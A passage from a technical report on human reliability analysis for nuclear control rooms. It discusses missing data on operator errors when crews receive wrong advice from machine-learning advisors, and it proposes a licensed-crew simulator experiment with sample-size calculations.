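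With so few crews, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Even 35 percent is far above the 0.0082 (0.82 percent) that the NRC staff calculated for cognitive failure in their feed-and-bleed example, where the gauges work. The result shows that training and written procedures do not reliably protect licensed crews from a misleading source. It provides little evidence about how crews would treat a separate advisor that contradicts working gauges. However, an advisor that read the same failed gauges could easily have made the same mistake as the crews.

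### Are there nuclear data on AI advice?

In 2024, Kang and Lee counted misdiagnoses by nuclear engineering students who used a neural network's diagnosis on a reactor simulator. *Report 5*, the wiki summary that proposed new failure modes, states that no empirical data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026, which is wrong if taken literally. The claim is fair if it means data that could set an error probability for licensed crews, because the experiment did not include licensed crews or deliberately wrong advice.

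A study is useful for IDHEAS only if it counts both errors and opportunities for error, separately for correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. It must also define failure as missing a plant requirement, such as starting feed and bleed in time.

To update IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to search earlier studies for error data from fully digital control rooms. These data should improve the weights for screens and computerized procedures, but they will help with those for machine-learning advice only if some of the crews in those studies received it.

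### New reactors and simulated operators

The lack of data is also a concern for new reactor designs. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, describe IDHEAS-DATA as built primarily from simulator data and other sources specific to conventional light-water reactors. They argue, without testing it, that more automated designs may shift errors toward situations where data are sparse. The IDHEAS-DATA draft does contain many entries from aviation, medicine and laboratories, but its nuclear entries come mostly from conventional plants, so the concern is reasonable.

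A review of microreactor studies from 2020 to 2025 found only eight that quantified human error. One of these used a formal human reliability method, but it did not adjust the method's base probabilities for working conditions.

Radziszewski and Sakurahara also estimated how much uncertainty sparse data add. They invented a 21-row dataset resembling IDHEAS-DATA and fitted a simplified version of the IDHEAS-ECA formula to it. Their Bayesian method starts with a wide range for each unknown value and narrows it as data come in. In their three examples, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. They say the ratio can reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three data entries.

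These ratios may be too low, because the analysis assumes that no weight exceeds 5, whereas IDHEAS-ECA contains weights of 10, 14 and 30. If a weight has no data, as with the missing weights for learned advisors, a uniform range from 1 to 5 gives a ratio of 4 between the two percentiles, and a range from 1 to 30 gives almost 12. The method also can't detect when a rate came from the wrong kind of task, such as when pilots' readback errors are used to estimate errors in reactor diagnosis. Radziszewski and Sakurahara are now applying the method to the real database.

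Researchers can also respond to sparse data by simulating the operator. *Human Error, Reliability, Resilience, and Performance* (2025), a collection edited by Boring, describes HUNTER, a virtual operator that follows procedures while connected to a plant simulator and generates synthetic performance data. This is promising for tasks in which operators mostly carry out written steps. For advice, the programmers would have to specify how often the virtual operator accepts a wrong recommendation, and the resulting error rate would largely repeat their assumption. To validate the model, researchers would need to use it to predict the errors of real crews in runs that they hadn't used to build it, which they can't do for wrong advice until somebody has measured those errors.

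### Analysts who disagree

Better data won't produce consistent estimates if analysts choose different failure modes and factors for the same event. In the international study, 14 teams of analysts received the scenario and procedures for the feedwater accident and predicted how likely the crews were to fail. Most teams did not identify the masked steam generator levels as a main cause of failure, and they predicted much lower failure probabilities than the crews' results showed. The teams used various methods, so the study did not test IDHEAS-ECA, but any method depends on the analyst noticing what will mislead the crew.

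The choice of failure modes and factors matters in practice because NRC staff already apply IDHEAS-ECA to important events. Smith's *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events* presents the staff's evaluations of several of the most risk-significant human failure events in the agency's standard plant risk models.

The draft of IDHEAS-DATA shows why analysts need clear guidance on classification. The staff classified pilots' readback errors as failures of understanding. Another analyst could choose detection, which includes retaining and communicating information, or interteam coordination, since pilots and controllers are separate groups. The draft also lists the seven failed crews twice, attributing the failures to masked information in one entry and to masked information plus an unfamiliar scenario in the other. With IDHEAS-ECA's values, that difference could raise the base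 probability from 0.2 to 0.28. For wrong advice from a machine-learning advisor, the base probability is 0.05 or 0.3, depending on which of two plausible readings of the information table the analyst chooses.

### An experiment to measure the missing rates

Researchers could fill the largest gap with a simulator experiment in which licensed crews face the same accidents with no advisor, with correct advice and with wrong advice. They should script the advisor's output, because a model good enough to install would make too few mistakes during the experiment. The scripted mistakes should copy errors that real models make.

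Three accident scenarios would cover the first three failure modes. For detection, the advisor gives no alert while steam generator levels fall. For understanding, it displays "loss of coolant accident" during a tube rupture. For decisionmaking, it correctly reports that the reactor has lost its heat sink but recommends waiting for main feedwater. Eye tracking and recordings of the crew's conversation would help analysts assign each failure to the right mode. They should separately count errors that the crew later corrects, because IDHEAS-ECA has its own term for recovery.

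Crews will probably become more suspicious after they catch the advisor making a mistake, so each crew should have several runs with correct advice before its first run with wrong advice. That first run with wrong advice gives the cleanest measure of over-reliance. Recording crews' own diagnoses before showing them the advisor's may make them rely less on the advice, so researchers could do this with only half the crews.

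The number of runs depends on how rare the failure is. If *p* is the true failure rate and *r* is the acceptable relative error, an estimate with 95 percent confidence needs about

*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* × *r*²)

independent runs. The last column of the table sets *r* to 0.5, which means an estimate within half of the true rate in either direction.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | Runs to estimate the rate within 50% |
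|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 139 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,522 |

If wrong advice makes crews fail about 30 percent of the time, 36 crews, each doing one run with wrong advice, would be enough for a rough estimate. That is more than three times as many crews as the international study had, but it is conceivable if several plants take part. If the failure rate is 10 percent, the experiment would need 139 crews. Measuring a weight takes more crews because it needs two rates. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.3 with readings beside the label to 0.6 with readings on another panel, researchers would need about 42 crews in each group, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

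A failure rate of 0.01, which is plausible when the advice is right, is too low to measure in a single experiment. Repeated runs by the same crew add less information than runs by different crews, because a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again. If each crew does eight runs with right advice and the correlation between its runs is 0.1, the required number of runs rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 2,590 runs or 324 crews. Estimates of rates this low usually come from long operating records. For example, the German maintenance data in IDHEAS-DATA include seven selections of the wrong control in 8,058 operations.

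Plants that install an advisor could record in SACADA whether its advice was right, wrong or absent in each training session. Data on the error rate with right advice would then accumulate from sessions that crews attend anyway. To choose between displays, researchers could start with people who are easier to recruit than licensed crews. An NRC program tests novices, formerly licensed operators and other people with nuclear expertise, such as former plant designers. Tests with these participants could show which display leads people to accept fewer of the advisor's mistakes, and researchers could then reserve licensed crews for measuring the error rate with that display.
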